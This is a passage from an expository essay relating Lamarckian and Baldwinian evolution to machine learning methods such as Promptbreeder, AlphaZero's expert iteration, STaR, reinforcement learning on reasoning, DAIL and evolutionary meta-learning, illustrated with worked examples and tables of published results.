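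In the later study, *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance* (1999), Sasaki and Tokoro evolved small neural networks that had to learn rules for telling food from poison. They varied how much of a parent's learned weight changes its offspring inherited. When the environment changed, populations that inherited less were more stable and adapted better, and the population that inherited none adapted best.

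Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024), in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, found the opposite. They evolved simulated robots that had to reach a series of targets on flat or rugged ground. Each newborn robot had 280 trials to improve its controller, the program that moves its joints. Each joint's position on the body determined where its controller settings were stored in the genotype, so Luo and colleagues could copy learned settings straight back into it. The ground stayed the same or changed two or five times over 30 generations.

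The Lamarckian robots did better in all six set-ups. When the ground started rugged and changed five times, they finished about 33 per cent fitter than robots that learned but passed on nothing. (Both teams call their comparison population Darwinian, but its members learn, so in the terms used here it is Baldwinian.)

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. The Lamarckian robots' fitness dropped suddenly when flat ground became rugged, which fits the instability Sasaki and Tokoro found. But their fitness recovered in the next generation, while the comparison population's fitness kept declining for another generation or two.

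Several differences between the set-ups could explain the quick recovery, though neither study tested these explanations. Much of what a robot learns about moving its joints on flat ground probably still helps on rugged ground, whereas what a network learned about food may be wrong once the rule changes. Each new robot also had 280 trials to adjust its inherited settings before selection. Sasaki and Tokoro's networks had to gain energy while still learning, so an inherited mistake probably did more harm. Thirty generations is also very little time for a Baldwinian population to accumulate useful variations.

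In Thomsen and Rasmussen's simulation, Lamarckian agents did best when the environment changed quickly, and Darwinian agents did best when it changed slowly. Baldwinian agents came in between in both cases. Thomsen and Rasmussen attribute the reversal to learning, which becomes a burden when there is little new to learn. Their problem has no local optima, because every extra matching digit raises fitness.

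Loss of variation may have contributed to the reversal. In a constant environment, every agent in the Lamarckian population reached maximum fitness and stopped trying new digits. Lamarckian agents in this model copy themselves without errors, so learning is their only source of new variation. If the environment changed after that, the population would have no way to respond.

### Promptbreeder's Lamarckian mutation

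Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, applied the word "Lamarckian" directly to a language model. Their system evolves the prompts that tell a model how to approach a task and never changes the model's weights. It keeps a population of 50 units, each containing prompts for the task and another prompt for varying them. It scores prompts on batches of 100 questions, then pairs up the units and replaces the lower-scoring unit in each pair with a mutated copy of the other, typically for 20 to 30 generations.

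The system chooses at random among nine kinds of mutation. The Lamarckian one takes a worked solution that led to a correct answer, presents it to the model as the work of a friend who was following an instruction, and asks the model what the instruction was. Fernando and colleagues treat the prompt as the genotype and the worked solution as the phenotype, so this mutation produces a new genotype from a successful phenotype.

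Turney had argued that if ideas spread by Lamarckian inheritance, the brain would have to do this kind of reverse engineering, turning a mature idea back into a form it could pass on. The prompt the model guesses may differ from the one that produced the solution, and it may not be a good prompt. The system still has to score it on other questions, so selection can discard a bad guess.

The system also reuses some worked solutions directly as examples for later questions. Fernando and colleagues do not call this Lamarckian, but it passes on what the model did without having to infer a prompt. With the PaLM 2-L model, the best evolved prompt solved 83.9 per cent of problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 80.2 per cent for a rival method. That result reflects the whole system, so it does not show how much the Lamarckian mutation contributed.

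An earlier method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, also inferred prompts from examples, but its developers abandoned repeated rounds because quality levelled off after about three. Fernando and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to a loss of diversity, and one of their own mutations filters out near-duplicate prompts before the model generates new ones.

They also describe STaR, a method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning, as a Lamarckian process of the same form. But STaR changes the model's weights, which it cannot read or rewrite as it can a prompt.

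### What may not carry over to gradient training

A Lamarckian program like those Benito and colleagues studied replaces the whole inherited string with the learned one. A gradient step, by contrast, changes the weights only slightly, and the model can usually still produce its old behaviour. Gradient training is therefore closer to Sasaki and Tokoro's populations that inherited only part of what their parents learned, although many small steps in the same direction can add up to a large change.

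The trap in the deceptive blocks may also be weaker for a language model. The Lamarckian program always returns to exactly 000, but a language model gives every response some probability. If it usually writes the equivalent of 000 but occasionally writes 011, and 011 earns a higher reward, a gradient step makes 011 more likely. The model can still get stuck if training has made 000 almost certain, because reward cannot reinforce a response that never appears. A model that gives nearly the same response every time would be the single-model counterpart of a uniform population.

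The Baldwinian way out of the trap is harder to reproduce. It works because the program can compare two strings that differ before any learning and keep the new one for what it could become through learning. Episodes sampled from one set of weights all start out the same, so they offer no such choice.

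## Expert iteration and AlphaZero: search results trained into a network

In 2017 two groups independently published a training loop that adjusts a neural network's weights towards the result of a search, and so resembles the Lamarckian programs described above. Anthony, Tian and Barber, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used it to train the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The comparison with Lamarck is an interpretation. Anthony and colleagues used an analogy from psychology, comparing the network to quick intuition and the search to slow, deliberate thought.

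### From search to training target

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which starts with random weights. Given a board position, it outputs a probability for each move, written p, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats five steps:

1. The network gives p and v for the current position.
2. A Monte Carlo tree search tries out continuations. Each simulation follows a line of moves to a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. The search favours moves that have led to good evaluations, and moves that have a high p but few visits so far.
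3. After 1,600 simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move. In the simplest setting, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new list, π, and the program picks its move from that list.
4. When the game ends, the program labels each position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. Gradient steps move p towards π and v towards z, and the updated network guides the next searches.

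The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights and c is a small constant. The first term contains only the outcome of the game, a single number. The second contains the content of the search, because π has an entry for every move. The third keeps the weights small, so that the network doesn't fit its training games too closely.

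The second term trains the network to copy the search's choices whether or not they led to a win. The game's result still affects later choices because it trains v, which the next search uses to evaluate positions.

### One update worked through

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search first favours A, but then finds a strong reply to it and spends most of its 800 simulations on B.

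| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Visits in the search | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| Target, π | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Gradient on the logit, p − π | 0.375 | −0.45 | 0.075 |
| Probability after one step of size 1 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Logits are the network's raw scores for the moves, before a standard formula turns them into probabilities. For the second term of the loss, the slope for each logit is p − π. Training moves each logit against its slope, so it lowers A's logit a lot, lowers C's a little and raises B's. The last row applies this step directly to the logits, whereas real training changes the network's weights and averages over thousands of positions at each step.

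A reward alone would give much less information. If the program had played A without searching and lost, the simple reward rule with R = −1 would change the logits by −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. This would also make A less likely, but it would raise the logits of the other two moves in proportion to their existing probabilities, because the loss gives no evidence about which of them is better.

Anthony and colleagues trained one Hex network on the share of search visits each move received and another only on the move the search finally chose. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally often, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. A 50-point lead means about a 57 per cent chance of winning. The researchers suggest that training on visit shares helps because it penalises a mistake less when the search found two moves almost equally good.

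### Selection and variety in the loop

AlphaGo Zero also had a step that resembles Baldwinian selection. The best player so far generated all the training games, and a newly trained network replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent of the games between them. Both networks used search in these games, so the test measured how well each set of weights played with search, and it did not change the winner's weights.

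*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero, which drops this test and updates one network continually. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The programs differed in other ways too, so the match doesn't measure the value of the test, but the loop works without it. Anthony and colleagues didn't use such a test either.

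The loop could have a version of the trap described in the last section. The search uses p to choose which moves to try, so if p is almost zero for a good move, the search may never test it, and then the target will never include it. Both DeepMind programs therefore mix random noise into p at the start of each search. The Hex program's search formula makes it try every available move at least once.

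### How gradients answer the inversion problem

Hinton and Nowlan had warned that Lamarckian inheritance requires working back from learned behaviour to the genes that would produce it. AlphaZero needs no such calculation, because the search gives its result in the same form as the network's output, a probability for each move. That output is also a differentiable function of the weights, so a small change in any weight has a calculable effect on it. For the second term of the loss, the slope for a single weight w is

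Σ (p − π) × (change in the move's logit per unit change in w)

summed over the moves. Backpropagation calculates this for every weight in one backward pass through the network.

The search doesn't have to be differentiable, because training treats π as a fixed target and discards the tree that produced it. Anthony and colleagues note that the result of a whole search can fit in a list of numbers well under a kilobyte. The network inherits the search's conclusion but has to develop its own way of reaching it.

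The slope of the loss is reliable only for small changes to the network's weights, so training takes many small steps. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions.

Gradients do not determine how the network will behave in positions outside the training data. As a small illustration, suppose a move's logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the position has certain features and 0 if it does not. In a training position with both features, the search calls for the logit to rise by 0.4. Many changes to the weights would achieve this:

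| Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Rise with both features | Rise with only the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All three fit the target equally well, but they make different predictions for a position with only the first feature. Gradient descent would reach the last, because the two weights have the same slope. That result comes from how the formula combines the weights, and the search provided no evidence for it. In a large network, the starting weights and the order of the training data also influence which solution training reaches.

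The first 100,000 Hex positions came from games that the search had played. Anthony and colleagues then let the network play, collected 300,000 of the positions it reached and ran the search on those. Training on the larger set made the network 120 Elo points stronger, though some of that gain may come from having four times as much data rather than more varied data.

### How much of the search the network absorbed

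The final Hex network in that experiment won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. The search ran 10,000 simulations per move, while the network chose each move in a single pass. By this measure, the network had learned to play about as well as the search.

The network first learned from a basic search that evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. When Anthony and colleagues used the trained network to guide the search, the guided search beat the basic one in 97 per cent of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the basic search, which takes about as much time as adding the network, won only 56 per cent of games against the original. The guided search could then train a better network, and later networks comfortably beat searches from earlier in training.

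AlphaGo Zero's network also learned a great deal from search, but it still played far worse without search than with it. After a longer training run of 40 days, Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 and the network alone at 3,055. The network alone was therefore almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, which had used search to defeat the European champion in 2015. But the 2,130-point gap between the network and the full program, taken literally, implies that the network would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against it.

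The question marks in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation persisted partly because selection against them weakened. The gap between p and π in AlphaGo Zero must have another cause, because the loss penalises every difference between them. One cause is that each improvement in the network also improves the search, so the target keeps changing. Another may be that some calculations are hard to do in a single pass through the network. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

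AlphaZero's chess network learned to do some calculation as well as to pick good moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) could predict from the network's internal activity whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. They concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search.

### How regular the order of learning was

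McGrath and colleagues also examined when chess concepts appeared during a million training steps. At many points, they fitted a simple formula to predict each concept, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity. They then tested how well the same concepts predicted the network's estimate of who would win.

Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to influence the network's estimate at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, and the network came to favour the common first move e4 within about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of training. d4 as White's second move became popular and then lost favour almost as quickly.

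The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik came to a similar conclusion without seeing these measurements. He compared games between networks from different stages of training and judged that they improved mainly in handling material between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, and in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000.

The concepts developed very similarly in a second training run. But runs with different random starting weights did not always lead to the same moves. The table gives the probability of two replies to the Ruy Lopez opening after a million steps.

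| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each run came to strongly prefer one reply, but the runs were evenly split on which one. McGrath and colleagues were not surprised, because the replies are about equally good in theory. When two moves are almost equally strong, small chance differences early in a run can determine which one the network prefers, and the loop may then reinforce that preference by generating more games with the favoured move. Someone who had seen one run could have predicted the broad order of learning in the next, but not which reply it would prefer.

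Even the broad order is known only for similar training settings. McGrath and colleagues note that the openings would have appeared earlier or later if AlphaZero had updated its self-play network at a different rate. The history of human play would have been a poor guide, since nearly all players in the earliest recorded games opened with e4 and first moves grew more varied over time, while AlphaZero started with all first moves equally likely and narrowed them down.

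Their method detects correlations, so the network may use a related quantity instead of the concept itself. It can also find only concepts that someone has thought to define. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, so a list of human concepts will miss part of what the network learned.

### Search and solver results in language models

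By 2025 researchers were using similar loops for language models. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes rStar-Math, in which a small model solves mathematics problems step by step, writing each step in both words and Python code. A tree search explores many steps, and running the code helps to reject bad ones. The resulting solutions are used to train both the model and a second model, which scores steps to guide the search. After four rounds on a set of 747,000 problems, a system with 7 billion weights solved 90.0 per cent of problems in the MATH test and 53.3 per cent in AIME, an American competition for school students. The system also searches when it answers, so these scores don't show how much of the search its weights absorbed.

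AlphaZero's visit counts give a probability for every move, but rStar-Math trains on complete written solutions, so the model inherits the steps as well as the answer. Many useful solvers don't provide steps. A poker solver, for example, may recommend calling 30 per cent of the time and raising 70 per cent, without giving a reason.

Yang, Shi and colleagues tried to supply the missing reasons in *LeAct* (2026). They give Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, a game position and a rough description of the solver's choice, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". The model writes eight possible explanations. Each explanation e receives the score

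Δ = log p(y | x, e) − log p(y | x)

where x is the position and y is the solver's action. A positive score means that the explanation makes the model more likely to choose that action. Yang and colleagues keep up to two of the best explanations with positive scores. They then train the model to write each one from the position alone, followed by the solver's exact probabilities. They repeat this for three rounds. The solver never improves, so unlike in AlphaZero, a better student does not lead to a better teacher.

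Yang and colleagues mainly compared LeAct with a form of expert iteration in which the model writes its own reasoning and answer eight times, then trains on the two attempts closest to the solver's answer. This method uses the solver's answer only to rank the attempts, while LeAct includes it in the training text. They also swapped the targets between the two methods. The table shows the results on a simplified form of poker, where lower numbers mean a perfect opponent could win less. The model scored 1.67 before these rounds of training.

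| How the model wrote its reasoning | Trained on the solver's probabilities | Trained on the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards, from the solver's action | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Forwards, without seeing the action | 1.03 | 0.44 |

Yang and colleagues attribute LeAct's advantage to how it selects explanations rather than to its training target. The table suggests that the advantage depends on the combination of the two. Training on the solver's probabilities helped when the reasoning had been written to support them and hurt when it had not. This is probably because the reasoning and answer often disagree in the second case, so the model learns to give an answer that doesn't follow from what it has just written.

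LeAct also did better in positions outside its training data. In one test, Yang and colleagues trained the model on five of the ten card ranks in a poker game and tested it on the other five. They measured how far its action probabilities were from the solver's, with 0 meaning identical. LeAct scored 0.72, compared with 2.07 for expert iteration and 2.11 for a model that copied the solver's probabilities without reasoning. The explanations reduced the error on unfamiliar cards, but it was still far above the 0.04 that LeAct scored when its training covered the whole game.

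## Self-taught reasoning: training on traces that reached the right answer

LeAct's method of writing explanations backwards from a known action closely resembles an older technique, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on reasoning traces it had written itself, some of them after seeing the answer. Fernando and colleagues later called STaR a Lamarckian process, but that description fits one half of the method better than the other.

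### The basic loop

STaR starts with a set of questions with known answers and about ten examples of written reasoning. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads the examples and a new question, then writes a trace and an answer.
2. The program discards the trace if the answer is wrong.
3. Gradient steps make the model more likely to write the remaining traces and answers.
4. The updated model attempts the questions again.

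This continues until accuracy stops rising. The only outside help is the list of correct answers. Unlike AlphaZero, the method does not use tree search to improve on the model's attempts.

Step 3 is close to the simple reward rule with a reward of 1 or 0. If J is the expected number of correct answers, its gradient is

∇J = Σ E[R · ∇ log p(r, y | x)]

where x is a question, r is the trace, y is the model's answer, and R is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. E is the average over everything the model might write, and the sum runs over all the questions. A wrong answer multiplies its term by zero, which has the same effect as discarding the trace. STaR only approximates this gradient, because the model writes its most likely trace instead of a random sample, and training takes several steps on the same traces.

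To avoid overfitting, Zelikman and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the original model in each round, so only text passes from one round to the next, not weights. This part of STaR is like Baldwin's social heredity. Within a round, though, training puts the content of the traces into the weights.

### Writing a trace with the answer in view

A question that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to the gradient, so the basic loop eventually stalls. It may also fail to start, as it did with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that solved too few sums to learn arithmetic this way.

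Zelikman and colleagues' solution was rationalisation. When the model fails a question, the program marks the correct answer in the prompt and has the model write a trace that leads to it. The prompt includes worked examples, one of which is a question about where people put their grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. Its trace is that the answer must be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a cart fits best. If the model's own trace ends in the right answer, the program removes the mark from the question and adds the trace to the training set. The model then learns to write the trace as if it had never seen the answer.

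The table gives results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of reasoning in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

These scores are now dated. With them, GPT-J nearly matched a GPT-3 model 30 times its size that was trained on answers alone and scored 73.0 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Only a year later, Promptbreeder's model solved more than 80 per cent of GSM8K.

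Rationalisation helped most where it produced many usable traces. It supplied traces for 8.5 per cent of the CommonsenseQA training questions but only 0.5 per cent of those in GSM8K. In arithmetic, the model with rationalisation learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent in one round. Without it, the model generally had to become good at one length before it made progress on the next.

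### Selected traces and acquired traces

When the model writes a trace without help, the trace is one it could already produce. The filter uses the known answer only to score the trace, so training on the trace is close to selection. In rationalisation, the model is given the answer before it writes the trace, so the answer can influence every step.

Suppose that the model has a 0.001 probability of using a certain line of reasoning when it sees only the question, and a 0.4 probability when it also sees the answer. The gain from the hint is

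log 0.4 − log 0.001 = log 400 ≈ 6.0 nats

where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. The model would need 1,000 attempts on average to produce this reasoning without the hint, but only 2.5 with it.

An exact policy gradient would correct for the hint by weighting each such trace by 0.001/0.4, or 0.0025. This would cancel the gain, because the reasoning would appear 400 times as often but count 1/400 as much. STaR omits this correction, so training reinforces the reasoning far more than it would if the model had to produce it unaided.

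But a gain of 6 nats doesn't prove that the reasoning is new to the model. Suppose the model answers the question correctly once in 400 unaided attempts, and uses this reasoning in 40 per cent of its successes. The reasoning's overall probability is then 0.4/400, or 0.001, as before. Someone who sampled thousands of unaided attempts and kept the correct ones would find this reasoning in 40 per cent of them, as often as with the hint. In that case the hint only reduces the number of attempts needed to make the same selection.

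But a language model that sees the answer may also write things it would never write while finding that answer. It may assume what it should prove, or skip a step because it already has the conclusion. We can't tell from the probabilities in the example whether this has happened or the search has just taken less compute. Such reasoning is the part of rationalisation that best fits the word "acquired", and it isn't necessarily an improvement.

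### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If training on unaided attempts is only selection, it should make a model more reliable without helping it solve any new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Before and after training, they gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table shows their results for a model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics.

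| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training greatly improved the model's first attempts, but with 256 attempts it solved slightly fewer problems than before. With repeated sampling, the untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

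Training can raise accuracy on the first attempt while lowering the chance of solving a problem within many attempts. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 30 to 90 per cent and lowers it on another from 1 to 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy on the first attempt rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent, but the chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts falls from 92 to 23 per cent. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training has this effect because it reinforces solutions to problems that the model already solves often and neglects those it rarely solves. The Lamarckian populations on graph problems lost diversity in a similar way.

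Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the untrained ones. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six. But their most direct test, which measured how likely the untrained model was to write the trained model's solutions, used only two problems. There was also an exception in programming, where the trained model solved 20 of the 51 problems they list, including one that its starting model had not.

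Others have found gains that sampling from the starting model does not match. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that prolonged training can let a model solve problems it could not reach before. They looked for such gains in a setting where they could check every step.

In one experiment, a small model first learned to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. If one rule shortens ae to c and another shortens bc to a, then bae becomes bc and then a. During reinforcement learning, the model began to write combined steps, such as bae to a, that had not appeared as steps in its earlier training. It needed these shortcuts because the hard problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the output limit. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved nothing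 in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved problems within 16.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on simplifying logic circuits. They used four levels of circuits that were too long for the usual method, with 40 circuits in each level. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits, from the easiest level to the hardest. The starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

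The output limit made these problems hard, so with more room the starting model might have solved many of them step by step. The experiments show that the model gained shortcuts, but they don't show that it learned to solve a new kind of problem.

### When selection can go beyond the starting model

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that both results can be right, because the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. In Qu's experiments, one operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying both in turn changes 41852 to 18524 and then to 48524. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts.

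Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models, but raised the third's first-attempt accuracy from 0 to 48 per cent. According to the logs, the third model differed from the others because it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training, so it had some successes to reinforce. The other two could also improve once they had some successes. After Qu gave one of them 100 worked examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 6 to 45 per cent.

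Two other studies fit this account. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems slightly harder than those in earlier training, but raised only pass@1 on problems of familiar difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes adding a few teacher traces for problems near the model's limit, so that later attempts sometimes succeed.

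Selection in stages can therefore produce solutions that a single round of selection is unlikely to find. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, each with a probability of 0.01. The starting model has a one in a million chance of writing all three, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately until its probability reaches 0.5, the chance of writing all three rises to 12.5 per cent. Every update reinforced something the model could already write, even though the full solution was practically out of its reach at the start. Selection produced Waddington's unheated flies with broken veins in much the same way.

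A gain beyond the starting model is therefore not enough to show Lamarckian inheritance. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the largest models. The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion weights, and the experiments that found new shortcuts and combinations used models with 4 billion or fewer.

### What the model copies along with the answer

Even when the model wrote a trace without help, training on it passes on more than its score, because the model learns to imitate the whole trace. A filter that checks only the answer keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, along with any undesirable tendencies in the trace.

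A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right one time in five, so a trace can reach the correct answer without sound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found traces that stated that the answer must have a certain property, then asserted without explanation that one option had it. Sampling more varied traces led to more correct answers that followed from incorrect steps, and in arithmetic the model's written working gradually became meaningless. The model also picked up the style of the traces it was trained on. Without the original examples in the prompt in later rounds, its writing gradually drifted away from theirs.

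Abdulsalam and colleagues measured this copying directly, because they could classify every rewrite as valid or invalid. They compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which, like STaR without rationalisation, trains only on successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and it left the model writing many more invalid shortcuts.

They attribute the difference to how the reinforcement learning method, GRPO, uses failures. It compares several attempts at the same problem and lowers the probability of those that fail. The pressure on any feature of a trace is proportional to

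(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with it)

Suppose four attempts succeed and four fail, and an invalid step appears in two of the successes and all four failures. The step's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less common. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on the four successes, two of which contain the invalid step. This may still make the step rarer, since it appeared in six of the original eight attempts, but the model is still trained to produce it. Neither method identifies which step caused a success.

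### Learning from expert solutions

If a model never solves a problem, a human expert's solution can supply the missing reasoning. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) collected solutions to 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. But training the model to imitate these solutions directly made it worse. Experts write for human readers and leave out steps that a model needs to write down.

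Mendes and colleagues therefore gave the model each solution and asked it to write a fuller version in its own words. These traces were about four times as long as the originals. But with the solution in view, the model often used unjustified steps to reach a result instead of deriving it. In one trace, it ignored the irrational part of an expression to get the right answer. A model trained to imitate the traces in the ordinary way learned these shortcuts too. It did well on the training problems but generalised less well to new ones.

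Their remedy, called Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), compares the student with two frozen copies of itself. The teacher copy sees the full expert solution. The other copy sees only the final answer and a list of intermediate results, so it tends to jump from one to the next. For each token of a trace, the loss is

KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ · KL(student ‖ shortcut copy)

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and γ is 0.1. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the copy that takes shortcuts.

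Suppose the teacher is equally likely to justify the next step or skip it, while the shortcut copy justifies it 10 per cent of the time and skips it 90 per cent. A student that only imitated the teacher would justify the step 50 per cent of the time. A student that minimised DAIL's loss would justify it with odds of (0.9/0.1)^(0.1/0.9), or about 1.28 to 1, which is a 56 per cent chance. The correction to each step is small, but it applies throughout the trace.

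The table compares the original model with two others trained on the same 417 problems.

| Test | Measure | Original | Reinforcement learning | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | pass@1 | 9.8% | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| | pass@128 | 51.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | pass@1 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| | pass@128 | 41.0% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | pass@1 | 6.8% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| | pass@128 | 33.5% | 32.8% | 37.8% |

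DAIL had almost the opposite effect to the reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues studied. It widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve, but did not improve its first attempts. When Mendes and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on more than 40,000 other problems, pass@1 on BeyondAIME rose to 4.9 per cent and pass@128 fell to 27.0 per cent. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on a stronger model's traces solved more problems at every number of attempts. Training on content from outside the model seems to extend its range, which rewarding its own attempts often does not do.

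Removing shortcuts accounts for only part of DAIL's gain. On BeyondAIME, imitating the teacher's probabilities without the second term raised pass@128 from 41 to 44 per cent. Adding the second term raised it by two more points, or two problems on a test of 100. Training the student to match the shortcut copy lowered the score to 38.1 per cent, which supports the claim that shortcuts do harm.

Models that write long reasoning traces often mentioned the expert solution they were supposed to keep hidden, so Mendes and colleagues let the student write each trace and replaced a token only when the teacher gave it a probability below 0.8. After training on 669 olympiad proofs in this way, Qwen3 models matched their earlier results with about half as many tokens.

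The hint also has to give the model enough information to use. Mendes and colleagues tried STaR's rationalisation on the 417 AIME problems, and the model performed worse than before training. They think the problems were too hard for the model to construct valid reasoning from the answer alone. Even a full solution did not help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics. After DAIL, its pass@128 on BeyondAIME was still 24 per cent, and its pass@1 had fallen from 0.64 to 0.47 per cent.

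## Selecting weights by how well they learn: meta-learning and evolution strategies

The methods in the last two sections mostly train a network on moves or text that it produced itself, often with help. A strictly Baldwinian method would instead select among several sets of weights by how well they learn. Researchers have built such methods for small neural networks, and since 2025 they have applied a closely related method to language models with billions of weights.

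### Evolving a starting point

Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, used evolution for meta-learning, which means learning how to learn a whole family of tasks. Each member of their population inherits a set of initial weights and some learning settings, such as the size of its gradient steps. In each generation, the program:

1. copies a member's initial weights and trains the copy on one task
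2. scores the trained copy, then discards it
3. repeats this for other tasks and adds up the scores
4. breeds from the initial weights of the members with the best totals, adding small random changes.

In the simplest test, a network had five gradient steps to fit a sine wave from ten points. The wave's height and position varied from task to task, so no fixed network could fit every wave. Evolution produced a network whose output was already a sine wave before any training. The shape shared by all the tasks had become innate, and the network learned the height and position of each wave through training.

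Fernando and colleagues compared this with MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a 2017 method that finds good initial weights by gradient descent. If θ is the initial weights, L is the loss on a task and α is the step size, one step of learning gives

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

and MAML adjusts θ to reduce the average of L(θ′) over many tasks. It discards the learned weights θ′, as a Baldwinian rule does, and *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) notes that other researchers have linked the two. But MAML uses more than a score, because it calculates how each initial weight affected the result after learning. That calculation becomes impractical when learning takes many steps, and it can't adjust settings that have no slope, such as a choice from a list. Evolution has neither limit. It did about as well as MAML on the sine waves, although MAML needed less data.

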